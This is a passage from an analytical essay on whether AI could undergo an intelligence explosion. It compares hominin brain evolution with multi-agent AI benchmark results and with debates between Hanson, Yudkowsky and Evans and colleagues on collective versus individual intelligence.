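Evans, Bratton and Agüera y Arcas (2026), in *Agentic AI and the next intelligence explosion*, go further than Hanson. They write that each earlier intelligence explosion came from individuals combining into a larger social unit that could think as a whole, not from "an upgrade to individual cognitive hardware". Their examples are primate groups, human language, and the institutions that grew up around writing and law. A Sumerian scribe who kept grain accounts did not understand the economy he helped to run, and in that sense the accounting system was more intelligent than he was.

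They expect the next explosion to come from societies of people and AI agents. An agent is an AI model that acts on its own over many steps, such as searching the web or running programs. It could tackle a hard problem by making copies of itself, giving each a part of the work, and combining the results. They predict an intelligence "growing like a city" and think that policies against a single all-powerful machine may be aimed at something that will never exist. They would put as much effort into institutions for agents as into the agents, including AI systems that audit other AI systems.

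The biology fits only some of their examples. For primates, they cite Dunbar's finding that intelligence rose with group size, but Dunbar measured the neocortex, which is part of each individual's brain. Later studies found that diet predicted brain size better than group size did. Agüera y Arcas himself had used "social intelligence explosion" to mean a rapid rise in brain volume. Writing, law and bureaucracy are much better examples, because they appeared when brains had stopped growing or were shrinking.

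The record therefore supports the narrower claim that a society can become far more capable without better brains once its members can talk and teach. Before that, brains and societies seem to have changed together. An elaborate society is not enough by itself, since ants and wasps live in such societies and have not invented writing. If AI follows the hominin precedent, better models and better organisation could both make it more capable.

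The two forecasts could also describe the same system. Yudkowsky uses the word "agency" to include a well-coordinated group, so a million copies of one model working towards one goal would count as his single improving AI. Evans and colleagues could call the same copies a society. The practical difference is whether the agents have separate owners and goals. If they do, some can check the power of others, as the proposal for auditing requires.

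### If more intelligence paid, why aren't people smarter?

A common argument against any intelligence explosion is based on the evolution of the human brain. Intelligence made people the dominant animal, so evolution should have kept increasing it for as long as the increase improved survival and reproduction. Since the increase stopped, returns to intelligence must already be diminishing, and machines should reach the same limit not far above the human level.

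The first half of this is roughly right if the brain is near an equilibrium between benefits and drawbacks. But that equilibrium holds for one kind of animal in the conditions in which it evolved, and several of the drawbacks do not apply to computers.

The size of a computer is not limited by the width of a birth canal. Computers need energy, but their owners can buy far more of it than any animal could get from food. The human brain runs on about 20 watts, so a data centre that draws 100 megawatts uses about as much power as five million brains.

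Free riding among AI agents also depends on who owns them. In the example of the ten hunters, selection removed a useful ability because the hunter who had it bore the whole burden and got only a tenth of the benefit. A company that runs all ten agents gets the whole benefit, so it would make the improvement. But if ten companies each own one agent and share the proceeds equally, a company that improves its agent bears the full cost and gets only a tenth of the benefit.

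Other limits come from the task and apply to any mind. Random moves are as unpredictable to a machine as to an animal, and a machine also has to decide when to stop searching. Signals between computers also take time, though they travel much faster than nerve impulses.

Machines don't have the bodily limits on human brain size, such as the width of the birth canal, so the end of human brain growth is poor evidence that machines will reach a ceiling. The absence of those limits is equally poor evidence that their progress will accelerate, because it would not make returns rise. A developer can keep enlarging a model even if each enlargement helps less than the last, as long as the improvement is still worth the money.

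### Do better agents gain more from teamwork?

Human teams show how much can be lost when people combine their thinking. In 1999 more than 50,000 people played an online chess game together against Garry Kasparov, then world champion. Four young chess stars helped to coordinate them, and about 5,000 people voted on a typical move. According to Yudkowsky, the crowd played far better than its best members could have alone, but Kasparov still won after four months. He had been reading the crowd's discussion forum, which makes the comparison less fair. The players could share their analysis only by explaining it in words, which is also how most teams of AI agents communicate.

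Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, compared lone agents with four types of team on six sets of tasks. They used nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic and gave teams and lone agents equal budgets for reasoning, so any messages within a team reduced the amount of reasoning it could do. The table gives average success rates across the models.

| Tasks | Lone agent | Best type of team |
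|---|---|---|
| Web research | 31.8% | 34.7% |
| Command-line work | 34.4% | 35.0% |
| Financial analysis | 34.9% | 63.1% |
| Repairing software | 52.2% | 51.1% |
| Crafting objects in Minecraft | 56.8% | 34.6% |
| Office work | 62.9% | 66.4% |

Financial analysis is easy to divide, since one agent can read company filings while another follows the news. Crafting an object takes a few steps in a fixed order, and splitting them between agents only adds messages. Averaged over all team types and tasks, teamwork made almost no difference (−0.3 per cent). Communication also grew faster than team size. By the researchers' fitted curve, a team of ten would need about 157 rounds of reasoning, compared with 7 for a lone agent.

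They concluded that teamwork tends to help when a lone agent succeeds less than about 45 per cent of the time and to do harm above that. If the rule is right, cooperation lowers the return to better models on such tasks, contrary to the claim that it raises the returns to intelligence. Suppose a weak model solves 30 per cent of tasks alone and 40 per cent in a team, while a strong one solves 60 per cent alone and 55 per cent in a team. Replacing the weak model with the strong one adds 30 percentage points for a lone agent but only 15 for a team.

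The evidence for the rule is weaker than it first appears. Office work is an exception in the table. The statistical term that produces the threshold is no longer reliable once one accounts for the similarity of results from the same set of tasks. The term that remains reliable shows only that tasks that are easy for a lone agent tend to be easy for teams too. Good models also have little room to improve on a fixed test. The social brain hypothesis is about problems that get harder as one's companions improve, and none of these tests includes such problems.

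Yang and Shi (2026), in *Does Multi-Agent Collaboration Pay When Agents Serve Users?*, tested the rule on customer service. They ran about 7,950 conversations in which another model played the customer of an airline, a shop or a phone company. In each team, one agent spoke to the customer, one used the database and one advised on company policy. The team did worse than a single agent in 12 of 13 valid comparisons and tied in the other. In the main analysis, its success rate was 28 percentage points lower on average. In the two comparisons where the rule predicted the team would do better, it did worse by 13 and 22 points.

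Some of this failure came from the team's design. The planning agent could not see the descriptions of the database tools, and about three quarters of its orders to change a record were not carried out exactly as written. Yang and Shi tested only small models, and their results varied too much to show whether the effect of teamwork gets better or worse as models improve.

Other work suggests that better models gain less from working in teams. *Terminal Agents Suffice for Enterprise Automation* (2026) found that pairing a planner with an agent that carried out the plan helped weaker models modestly, and that the benefit shrank as models improved. One reason may be that team members are too alike. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026), a review, warns that copies of one model given different roles do not automatically provide independent evidence.

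A runaway increase in intelligence depends on whether improving one individual is worth more when its companions are better. AI researchers can test this, and Kim, Gu and colleagues did so in part by mixing strong and weak models in teams for web research. When the workers were strong Anthropic models, teams succeeded 42 per cent of the time under a weak leader and 32 per cent under a strong one, but the benchmark had 100 questions, so chance could explain much of that gap. In centrally run teams of OpenAI or Google models, mixing strong and weak models made results worse. A full test would try every combination of weak and strong leaders and workers, on tasks that grow harder as the agents improve.

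### Debate inside one model

A model may also simulate other agents in its own reasoning. Kim, Lai and colleagues, including Evans and Agüera y Arcas, studied models that write out their reasoning before they answer (*Reasoning Models Generate Societies of Thought*, 2026). On 8,262 problems, these models' output contained self-directed questions, changes of perspective and reconciliations of conflicting views far more often than ordinary models' output did.

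To test whether this helped, the team identified a feature in a small model associated with surprise in conversation, as when someone says "Oh!". They strengthened it while the model played an arithmetic game that required combining given numbers to reach a target. Accuracy rose from 27.1 to 54.8 per cent. In a separate experiment, models rewarded only for correct answers and proper formatting began to produce more self-questioning without being trained to do so.

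Evans and colleagues take these results as evidence that reasoning is a social process even within one mind. But strengthening the feature also made the model check its work more often, so the benefit may have come from noticing mistakes rather than from anything social. The models had also learned from human writing, which is full of arguments and conversations. If one model can conduct a debate by itself, it needs other models less, which might help explain why better models seem to gain less from a team.

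### What carries over from animals to machines

The returns to intelligence can be weighed against its drawbacks in both hominin evolution and AI development, but the units differ. In evolution, returns are measured in offspring, whereas developers keep and extend the models that do well in tests or earn money. A trait that wins mates may not help a model do either, so no one can convert a hominin's fitness return into a forecast of an AI's progress.

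The part of the argument about rivalry applies to AI agents only when their goals conflict. Copies of one model that serve one owner are more like workers in an insect colony, with little reason to cheat each other and so little need for the intelligence to detect cheating, but they also know the same things. Agents from different companies can bring different knowledge to a joint task, but they again have to judge whom to trust.

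Advantages also spread differently between AI developers than between species. Hominins advanced beyond chimpanzees partly because useful genes could not cross between the two. AI developers can copy published ideas and hire each other's staff, which tends to keep their progress similar, but they can also keep discoveries secret. Yudkowsky accepts that much easier sharing would favour Hanson's view that growth would occur across the whole economy, unless returns were so high that the first project to find an improvement would win before anyone could copy it.

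An AI can help write the software for its successor and plan the experiments that test it, whereas no hominin could use its intelligence to redesign its own brain. Whether this makes AI development speed up depends on how quickly further improvements become harder to find. Researchers will have to measure that in AI development itself, because the fossil record contains no comparable process.
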